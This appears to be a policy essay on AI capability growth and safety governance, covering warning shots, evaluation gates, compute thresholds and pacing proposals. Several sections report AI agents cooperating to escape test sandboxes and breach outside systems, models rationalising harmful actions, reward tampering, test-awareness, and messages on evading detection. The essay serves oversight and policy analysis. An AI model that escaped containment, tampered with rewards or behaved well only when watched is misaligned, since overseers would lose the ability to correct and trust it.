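The wiki incident weakens that argument because those agents were doing ordinary web research. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that it suggested rogue behaviour might not be confined to tests of hacking. The incident is the best evidence against the argument, but it took more than three months to become public. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents.

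Outside investigators can make a warning harder to explain away, but only if companies let them see enough. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face breach mostly in one week, 7 to 13 July. Even so, METR found that about 700 agents had worked together on the attack, far more than one of the investigators had expected. The terms of the review excluded the earlier incidents in training and a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Nolan that groups like METR have a reason not to press companies too hard, because they depend on them for access.

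### Learning the wrong lesson

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI closed the security holes that its agents had been using, and on 7 July it resumed the tests. The next day, agents began getting out by other routes. Staff had treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software, but the broader problem was that agents were cooperating to get around whatever restrictions they met. Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of this in May, but the leaders who handled incidents did not know how significant it was.

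Anthropic's first explanation was also wrong. In July it described its incidents as closer to operational failures. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, and the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

To test this, researchers reran parts of the worst incident, which involved the model Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A company that had acted on the first explanation alone would have fixed its network settings and left the model's behaviour unchanged.

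Anthropic blames the early mistake partly on its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. The trade-off between speed and accuracy is real, and it is easier to manage when growth does not accelerate. If each attempt at a fix takes three months, including testing whether it worked, exponential growth leaves time for four attempts after a warning at level 4, while hyperbolic growth leaves time for only one.

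A fix can also remove the symptoms and leave the cause. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for the real world. When Anthropic built a monitor for its training environments, it also had to avoid rewarding models for evading the monitor, because such rewards could have made later warnings less likely.

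### Warnings that never come

Relying on warning shots fails if a system misbehaves only once it is capable enough to succeed. A system that could predict that people would correct it or shut it down for misbehaving might behave well until they no longer could. There would then be no warning before the system became dangerous, whatever the shape of capability growth.

A less extreme possibility is that the warning comes very late. If the danger starts at 8 and the first visible failure comes at 7, about five months remain on the quadratic, four months on the logistic, a little over two months on the exponential, and 13 days on the hyperbola.

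The incidents of 2026 don't fit the extreme case. The agents misbehaved often, left long records and usually failed to do lasting damage. Anthropic found that its models had neither pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks nor tried to evade oversight. Redwood Research attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's agents to a drive for high scores rather than a longer-term scheme.

But these findings show only that reckless systems give warnings. A system that waited patiently for an opportunity would not leave the same evidence, and some details suggest that warnings could become harder to see. Messages on the German wiki included ways to avoid detection. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its incident, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would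 have missed that incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe either.

Developers can depend somewhat less on accidents by producing warnings deliberately. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments that made cheating possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment showed what one kind of bad training could do, but not whether a capable model was already hiding something.

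Exercises for people can serve the same purpose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two that the institute ran in April and June 2025, in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI could do, a year before OpenAI's staff let the test on 27 June continue.

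Developers can also look for small signs of a problem during training and act on them at once. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs that a model was learning to game its rewards, so it discarded three days of training and changed the environments responsible. But by spring it was producing new training environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to judge each one that the automated system flagged. In April, the company stopped all changes to the environments for about a month to rebuild the checks.

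## Do tests before each scale-up work when growth accelerates?

Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for a month because its checks had fallen behind. An evaluation gate makes that kind of pause a rule by requiring release or further development to wait for tests or safeguards. The rule applies before anything goes wrong, so it may catch a danger that comes without a warning shot. But tests take time, and the shape of capability growth determines whether they can keep up.

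### What triggers a test?

The first company frameworks spaced tests by effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Tripling both raises effective compute ninefold. In 2023, OpenAI's draft called for tests at every doubling and Anthropic's policy called for them at every fourfold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Anthropic also tested every three months, because later training can improve a model without much extra compute.

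Anthropic soon found this schedule hard to keep. Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests finished three days late and that the company then extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work. The original policy also included a sixfold margin, meaning a model should stay below the dangerous level even with six times the effective compute. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to check this margin, and it admitted that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It dropped the sixfold figure in 2024.

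Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now mentions a compute interval only in its list of past changes. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that decision to publish the analysis, so the model may already be in use when the analysis appears.

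OpenAI and Google tie their rules to capability levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities. A "high" rating requires safeguards before release, and a "critical" one requires them during development too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the levels at which a model needs extra protection. An April revision strengthened security against insiders and well-funded criminals, but the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

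The biggest change is in what Anthropic must do when safeguards fall short. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026 it has promised to delay only if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Otherwise, pausing is optional. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

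This makes the length of a pause depend on the length of the lead. A company that is three months ahead but needs five months to make its model safe has no obligation to pause for the last two months.

### Gates on an accelerating curve

Suppose a developer tests at every fourfold gain and needs three months for each round of tests. On the four curves that start at 1 and reach 2 after twelve months, the gates come at these intervals, in months:

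| Curve | 1 to 4 | 4 to 16 | 16 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola | 18 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Exponential | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Logistic with ceiling 16 | 25 | never | never |
| Quadratic | 29 | 58 | 116 |

On the last three curves, the three-month tests always finish before the next gate. On the hyperbola, the first tests run from month 18 to month 21, in time for the next gate at month 22.5. The second tests start then and have run for only five weeks when the following gate arrives at month 23.6. The developer then has to stop and wait for the results or skip the gate.

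The old sixfold margin would have failed even sooner. If tests come at every fourfold gain, a sixfold margin leaves room for capability to grow by a factor of 1.5 while the next tests run. On the exponential, capability grows by a factor of 1.19 in those three months, so the margin is always wide enough. On the hyperbola, capability doubles during the first round of tests. It passes 6, the highest level the previous tests covered, at month 20, a month before the new results arrive.

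Testing on a fixed schedule fails in a different way. Testing every six months always gives testers the same amount of time, but on the hyperbola capability grows by factors of 1.33, 1.5 and 2 between successive tests, and then without limit.

An example in Anthropic's policy gives a sense of how close real gates might come to this problem. In the example, effective compute rises ninefold a year, so gates at each fourfold increase would be 7.6 months apart. If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would rise 81-fold a year and the gates would be 3.8 months apart. Another doubling would cut the interval to 1.9 months, less than the three months of testing assumed here.

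### If the developer really stops

A gate that nobody can skip changes the curve itself. Let m be the largest gain allowed between tests and T the shortest time from one gate to the next. By time t, at most t/T rounds of tests have finished, and each permits one more step. Capability therefore cannot exceed

A(0) × m^(1 + t/T)

If every step multiplies capability by the same factor and every test takes the same time, the tests limit growth to an exponential, however strongly AI feeds back into AI research. If each step is fourfold, and growth freezes during each three-month test and then resumes where it left off, the hyperbola's successive steps take 21, 7.5, 4.1 and 3.3 months, including the tests. Later steps approach three months but never get shorter than that. Capability reaches a million at about month 51, instead of just before month 24 without the tests.

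This still allows growth of fourfold every three months, or 256-fold in a year. A society with a nine-month response lag would face systems about 64 times as capable as the one that prompted the warning, compared with 1.68 times on the ordinary exponential. The overshoot would at least stop rising, so a large enough cut in the response lag would work permanently.

To make the limit safer, a regulator can lengthen the tests or shrink the steps. The shortest doubling time that can last is T/log₂(m):

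| Largest step | Time between gates | Shortest lasting doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 2 times | 3 months | 3 months |
| 1.19 times | 3 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 24 months | 12 months |

Setting only a minimum time or only a maximum size for each step does not guarantee that growth stays exponential. If each step takes at least three months but can be any size, capability can't become infinite in finite time, but its growth can still accelerate, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. If each step increases capability at most fourfold but can be as quick as the developer likes, capability can still follow the whole hyperbola.

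### How the limit could leak

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for speed limits on self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One option is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" may help to build its successors. The wait doesn't limit the size of each improvement, and whether it applies depends on what counts as significant. Fifteen improvements of 10% each compound to more than a fourfold gain, though a company might call every one of them minor. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates the effect of such a rule by assuming that it covers every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. A gate can account for small improvements by counting all gains since the last test, whichever model they appear in.

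Several companies could also get around a limit together. Suppose each company has to spend three months on tests after every step, but may then build a system up to four times the best one anywhere, tested or not. Two companies could take turns, each starting from the system that the other was still testing, and the industry would take a fourfold step every six weeks instead of every three months. Measuring every step from the best system that has finished its tests prevents this without holding back companies that are only catching up.

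Faster testing might remove the limit altogether. If AI takes over the tests and each round takes half as long as the one before (three months, then one and a half, then about three weeks), infinitely many rounds would fit into six months, and growth could again become singular. Companies have good reasons to want quicker tests, which would be an improvement if growth were exponential. But to control the shape of growth, a gate needs a minimum waiting time that applies even when the results come early.

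### Thresholds that look for acceleration

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it depends on the shape of growth. It applies if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July, Anthropic clarified that progress at a constant or slowing rate would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

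The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it either observes or expects, and the difference matters if growth is hyperbolic. On the curve 24/(24 − t), with t in months, the growth rate doubles by month 12. A company that waited until a full year of data showed twice the original progress would not see the doubling until month 17, seven months before the curve reaches infinity.

Anthropic has now used the earlier option. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own, though the company was uncertain about this. Amodei had said in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that AI had been advancing "drastically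 faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

OpenAI's critical level for self-improvement is closer to a measure of speed. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time similar progress took in 2024, and to keep this up for several months. On the hyperbola, growth reaches five times its starting speed by month 19. If "several" means three, OpenAI would confirm that the level had been reached with less than two months left. The framework also has an earlier trigger, an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, so OpenAI wouldn't have to wait that long.

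However, noticing acceleration does not slow it down. When its threshold applies, Anthropic plans to strengthen security, keep records of all critical development work and examine its models more closely. It will also seek outside review of any risk report that covers such a model and leaves out important information, and it asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving the report. None of these steps requires development to stop during the review.

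### Gates in practice

A test result can lead to quick disclosure. In August, OpenAI told the public about Astra's possible hacking abilities the day after concluding that it could not rule them out.

In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned because the model had failed internal safety tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

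This is good evidence that a leading company will give up a planned release because of a test. It is weaker evidence on whether gates can control growth. The gate kept one model from the public, but OpenAI still developed a later one, GPT-6.2 Astra, and released it about seven weeks after the news broke.

In November, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep pace, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that it also postponed training its next model from November to January. The postponement limits scaling directly, though Anthropic chose its length and other research continued.

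### Jumps and safety margins

A test of today's model can justify building a stronger one only if the results predict what the stronger one will be like. Anthropic admitted that it could not establish its sixfold margin, but argued that the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. It added that it might later need numerical predictions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour among the limitations of its analysis.

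Even if the developer obeys every rule, a dangerous ability can jump past the safety margin between one test and the next. Effective compute measures a system's inputs, and a fourfold increase in it could produce an eightfold gain in some dangerous ability. The exponential limit would then hold for effective compute but not for that ability. A wider margin helps only if it is wider than the jump, and nobody knows the size of a jump in advance.

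The developer can still test the new system after training and before using it. This requires no prediction, but the dangerous system already exists by then, so the tests are safe only if the developer can contain it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. When capabilities jump, a secure testing environment may therefore help more than a larger margin.

### Models that notice the test

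*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, passing a test before scale-up is weak evidence of safety.

The figure does not show that the model was hiding anything, or how often it suspects a test in ordinary use. If it suspects one just as often there, its suspicion cannot help it tell tests from ordinary use, and its behaviour in tests might be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The worrying case is a model that suspects a test much more often when it is being tested. Tests of skill are less vulnerable than tests of behaviour because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks, although it could deliberately do badly.

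Anthropic's policy states that once AI can automate research, AI systems may produce much of the evidence about their own safety and may be able to manipulate it. The policy recommends very high standards of evidence at that point. Meeting them would probably take longer, while accelerating growth would leave less time for testing.

If each scale-up has to wait for its tests to finish, longer tests slow growth further. For example, if each scale-up is fourfold and the tests take three months, then four, then five, growth would be slower than exponential. If tests aren't allowed to delay scale-ups, the developer can only make them less thorough or let them fall behind.

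### Should governments require the tests?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced AI to aircraft, which need a regulator's approval before they carry passengers. He proposes mandatory tests by qualified outsiders for models above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, subject to protections against political favouritism.

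His November proposal covers training and internal use as well as release. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block those activities too. Only this broader power could produce the exponential limit derived above, because a rule covering only public release would let a company use each model to build the next. Mandatory tests would also remove the competitive reason for skipping a gate, at least within the countries that enforced them.

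A public regulator would have to work quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complains that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the approval process in the United States and Europe. If AI tests took that long, requiring companies to pass them before each scale-up would nearly halt development, and companies would press for exemptions.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises a deeper objection to making developers prove that each model is safe. It compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes might be weaker than expected. The shape of growth determines how long a safety margin lasts. A margin of 1.5 lasts seven months at every level on the twelve-month exponential. On the hyperbola, it lasts eight months at level 1, two months at level 4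 and about two weeks at level 16.

Westover also argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. If he is right, honest auditors would refuse every such model, and the tests would in effect cap capability. He thinks it more likely that commercial pressure would prevail and companies would carry on with official approval. Lifland, who supports mandatory testing, expects disputes over which models to block, but would still rather have the government decide than the companies. His group prefers to slow AI by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research, which does not require proving that any particular model is safe.

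## Which curves can limits on computing power control?

To enforce the kind of cap that Lifland's group prefers, a regulator would have to know who has the chips and how much they use them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can track and restrict computing power. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in a large data centre that is hard to hide. Officials can count the chips and the operations they perform. Chips are physical objects, so governments can keep them from people more easily than algorithms, which anyone can copy. Very few firms can make the chips. Ownership of computing power has also become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

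However, finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Owners would have to monitor their customers' work and distinguish AI from other computing, which would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

Governments can use this control in different ways. A threshold imposes duties on anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computation. A cap limits the computation itself. Export controls keep chips out of particular countries.

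### What the laws count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A model can also qualify because of its capabilities, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the training threshold to matter most in practice because it is the only clear criterion in the law.

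California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the first training run. New York's RAISE Act now covers the same models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states face federal opposition. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

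Both states reserve their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for large developers. California defines these by revenue of more than $500 million a year, and New York has switched from a computing power test to a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A revenue test doesn't weaken as software improves, but it could miss a company that uses its best models for its own research and sells little.

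The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4. It took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 50 times the European threshold and five times the American ones. None of these laws would have prevented it, because they impose duties on developers of large training runs but don't limit the size of the runs.

### How long a threshold lasts

A legal threshold works only while the computation that went into a model is a good guide to what it can do. Suppose a dangerous capability at first takes 100 times as much computation as the threshold. The law covers the first developer to reach it, but better software then lets others reach it with less computation, until someone can do so without exceeding the threshold. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, this takes log 100 / log 3, or 4.2 years. If software progress accelerates, and the computation needed falls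 threefold in the first year, ninefold in the second and 81-fold in the third, it takes about 2.3 years.

Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but that takes time too. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about 18 months before it takes effect, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The last three columns below give the factor by which the computation needed would fall during an 18-month revision, depending on when the revision starts.

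| Yearly reductions | Capability slips under the threshold after | Revision starts now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.7, 1.3, … | Never | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3, 3, 3, … | 4.2 years | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 10, 10, 10, … | 2 years | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 3, 9, 81, … | 2.3 years | 9 | 81 | 6,561 |

The steady tenfold decline uses up the original margin sooner than the accelerating one does, but lawmakers could keep up with it indefinitely by setting each new threshold 32 times lower than the amount of computing power that is currently dangerous. If the decline accelerates, any fixed margin eventually becomes too small. If progress slows as in the first row, the total reduction never reaches ninefold, so the original law is enough.

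A lower threshold widens the margin but also covers universities and small firms whose models are harmless. Even a 100-fold margin would disappear at once if a new method cut the computation needed by a factor of 100.

Nobody knows the rate of decline with much precision. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. A 100-fold margin would last 6.6 years at the low end of that range and 14 months at the high end. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates about twentyfold a year for "catch-up" progress, which is the decline in the computation needed to match a level someone has already reached. This is the rate that matters for a threshold once the first developer has crossed it.

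Developers can catch up using little computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Among the leading developers, too, capability has become less closely tied to training computation. GPT-5 took less computation to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

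### Running a model is not training it

Some computation has moved from training to inference, the running of finished models. "Reasoning" models do better when they compute for longer before answering, and companies need more and more chips for inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used more of its computing power for research and development than for inference in 2024, but split it about evenly between the two in 2025.

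Thresholds on training compute don't count inference, although the same chips can serve customers one day and run AIs that do research the next. A cap on all of a company's chips would count both training and inference, but the unit would still matter. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A cap on operations per second would have missed part of the growth in capacity to run agents.

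Running costs have fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about $0.30 a question in early 2025 to $0.0004 within 18 months.

That 13 is the wrong number for the threshold calculation because it measures what people pay to run a model, which also depends on chip prices, profit margins and competition. The price falls fastest, by about 75-fold a year, soon after a model first reaches a given score, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium at that point. Developers can also lower the price by training a small model for longer, which increases the training computation. The price does determine how many copies of a dangerous model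 someone can afford to run.

### Export controls and the length of a lead

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. The restrictions depend on China being unable to make, smuggle or rent enough chips to catch up. The gap is still wide. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia (Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). For comparison, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

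How long a lead a sevenfold advantage gives depends on whether software spreads. If the same ratio applies to each country's largest training runs, and Chinese developers can use any American method as soon as it exists, they can match an American model once the computation it needs has fallen sevenfold. If that computation falls threefold every year, this takes 21 months whenever the model is released. On the accelerating path, where it falls by factors of 3, 9 and 81 in successive years, it takes 17 months for a model released now, 11 months for one released a year later and 5 months for one released the year after that. The controls would then have to keep widening the gap in chips to preserve the same lead.

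If software doesn't spread and AI does the research, the controls have the opposite effect, because acceleration would turn a moderate lead in hardware into an overwhelming lead in capability. In the feedback equation, with the median figure for crowding, seven times the computing power makes progress 3.2 times as fast. If the leader follows the hyperbola from the four-curve comparison, it reaches level 8 at month 21, when the follower has reached only level 1.4.

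Controls on chips do little about models that people can already download. GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with freely available weights, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe.

### When only the software improves

Hardware supply is still growing, but more slowly than before. The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips now rises about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. So the main worry about acceleration is software.

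If a company's software improves while its chips and the size of its training runs stay the same, a threshold on training compute adds no protection beyond any duties it already imposes. A company whose runs are below the threshold stays below it however capable its models become. A company already above it keeps its existing duties but gets no new ones, even if its models become a thousand times as capable.

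A cap on total computing power might still help, because researchers need chips to find out which ideas work. Whether it would depends on how well AI researchers could make up for missing experiments by thinking harder. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the question with a standard economic formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of research labour and α is the weight of computing power. The exponent ρ measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, Y approaches a maximum of α^(1/ρ) × K as researchers are added. With α at ½ and today's computing power, progress could become at most twice as fast if ρ is −1, 32 times as fast if it is −0.2, and about 1,000 times as fast if it is −0.1. If ρ is zero, there is no maximum. Since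 the maximum is proportional to K, a cap that halved the available chips would halve the maximum too.

Economists' estimates of ρ for other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, but Forethought thinks the value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. It gives reasons of varying strength. One is that the economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while an explosion would change that ratio by many factors of ten. Another is that the estimates cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. Forethought concludes that a shortage of chips probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages, though it could later.

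Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the ratio of research computing power to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. Any value above 1 means that labour can readily replace computing power, so this estimate would leave room for an intelligence explosion.

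They then assumed that only the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs matters. Those runs had grown so much that each such experiment was becoming more expensive, even though computation was getting cheaper. Under this assumption, the elasticity was about zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of training computation. The exact fraction matters little, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong. Assuming a fixed fraction is a bigger problem for the second result, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

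So the dispute is largely about whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, a company with better software can run more experiments on the same chips, because each one needs less computing power. Forethought points out that leading training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips over the past decade. The number of near-full-size experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, yet software progress did not slow. This is the best evidence against a strict bottleneck, and the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace is also evidence against one.

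The best evidence that freezing computing power would also slow software progress is that some improvements show their full value only at large scale. Ho describes experiments in which the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of past software progress came from running a few such ideas at ever larger scales, freezing the scale would stop that part of the progress. However, these experiments were tiny by current standards, and gains from better training data might not depend on scale in the same way.

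Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, take a middle position, giving computing power about two thirds of the weight in research and labour one third. That cuts the returns ratio to a third of its earlier value and puts all their estimates below 1, so progress would slow down. They assumed software efficiency improves threefold a year. With Ho's later guess of tenfold, the same formula gives about 0.7. The ratio passes 1 only if efficiency improves more than about thirtyfold a year, which is still within Ho's range.

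The two camps' estimates are closer than you would expect from their arguments. Forethought puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10% to 40%, and Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts it at about 15%. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover, which would be a small-scale trial of a cap on computing power.

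### What shape does a cap leave?

If the total supply of chips is fixed, the exponent in the growth equation is r = 1 + λw − β, where w is the weight of AI labour in research, λ reflects crowding, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. The table uses Forethought's median figures of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25.

| Weight of AI labour | Exponent r | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
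| 1 (labour can replace experiments) | 1.35 | 22% shorter |
| ½ (Forethought's later model) | 1.05 | 3% shorter |
| ⅓ (Ho and Whitfill) | 0.95 | 4% longer |
| 0 (labour is useless without more experiments) | 0.75 | 19% longer |

The same cap can therefore leave growth accelerating or make it slow down. A stricter cap changes only the speed. For example, halving a company's chips slows its progress by about a third.

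Even in the last row, capability never stops growing. It rises roughly as the fourth power of time, so only its percentage growth rate falls. A hardware cap puts a ceiling on capability only if there is also a limit to what software can get out of each chip. That ceiling is the best possible software multiplied by the permitted hardware, so cutting the hardware tenfold lowers it tenfold. This does little if the software limit is far away. Davidson and Houlden put that limit 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated researcher, and a tenfold cut in hardware removes one of them. The cap would produce a ceiling soon enough to matter if software gains ran out early, for example because most of them depended on larger training runs.

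Capping the size of individual training runs without limiting total computing power could even speed up research. If researchers need experiments close in size to the largest run, halving the maximum size lets them run twice as many experiments on the same chips.

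## How do proposals to slow AI change the shape of the curve?

Limits on chips restrict one input to AI progress, so how long they delay it depends on the other inputs. Pacing proposals start with a desired delay and can use any means that achieve it.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) sets out four options. The group, which also produced *AI 2027*, wrote it in about a week in response to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement from AI company staff that eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. It calls the proposals tentative:

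- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, including those that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for published safety research (perhaps 25%)
- a lag of perhaps nine months before a company may use a new model for AI research
- a cap on the risk that each company may run per month, as judged by outside assessors

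The group would start with the pause because it is the simplest, then move to either the shares or the lag, and end with the risk cap. All four slow AI down, but they add time at different points on the curve.

### A pause, or a smaller share of the chips

A government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. Auditors would have to check that the customers were outsiders and that the companies weren't training on the results. Companies might generate and store training data in advance, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run, but they couldn't train a new frontier model. The pause would therefore add time only at the level of capability reached when it began.

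Minimum shares would let safety research continue on about 5% of the chips. Safety and capability research overlap, and a regulator would struggle to tell them apart, so the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from their safety share. A company that secretly used that share to improve its models would have to share the improvements with its competitors. Too much openness could make the safety work less useful, because companies would keep their best methods out of it. The group would therefore start at about 5% and raise the share once the rules worked.

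*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) develops this option into a cap on the share of computing power that goes to capability research. Companies would log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in the proposal's full version that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If the cap were 15% and a company hid another 6% of its chips, it would be doing research with 21%, and its progress would be about a fifth faster at the median figure for crowding. That much cheating is tolerable because it would change only the speed of progress.

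Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They don't expect a year to be enough and would use it to set up something more durable.

The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant share adds most of its time at fairly low capability, where time is worth least. Later on, the risks of going too quickly are higher and the AI systems are better able to help with safety. A model by the economist Li Gan makes it possible to see how large this effect could be. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows AI from the point where it automates machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 between the two:

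dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK)

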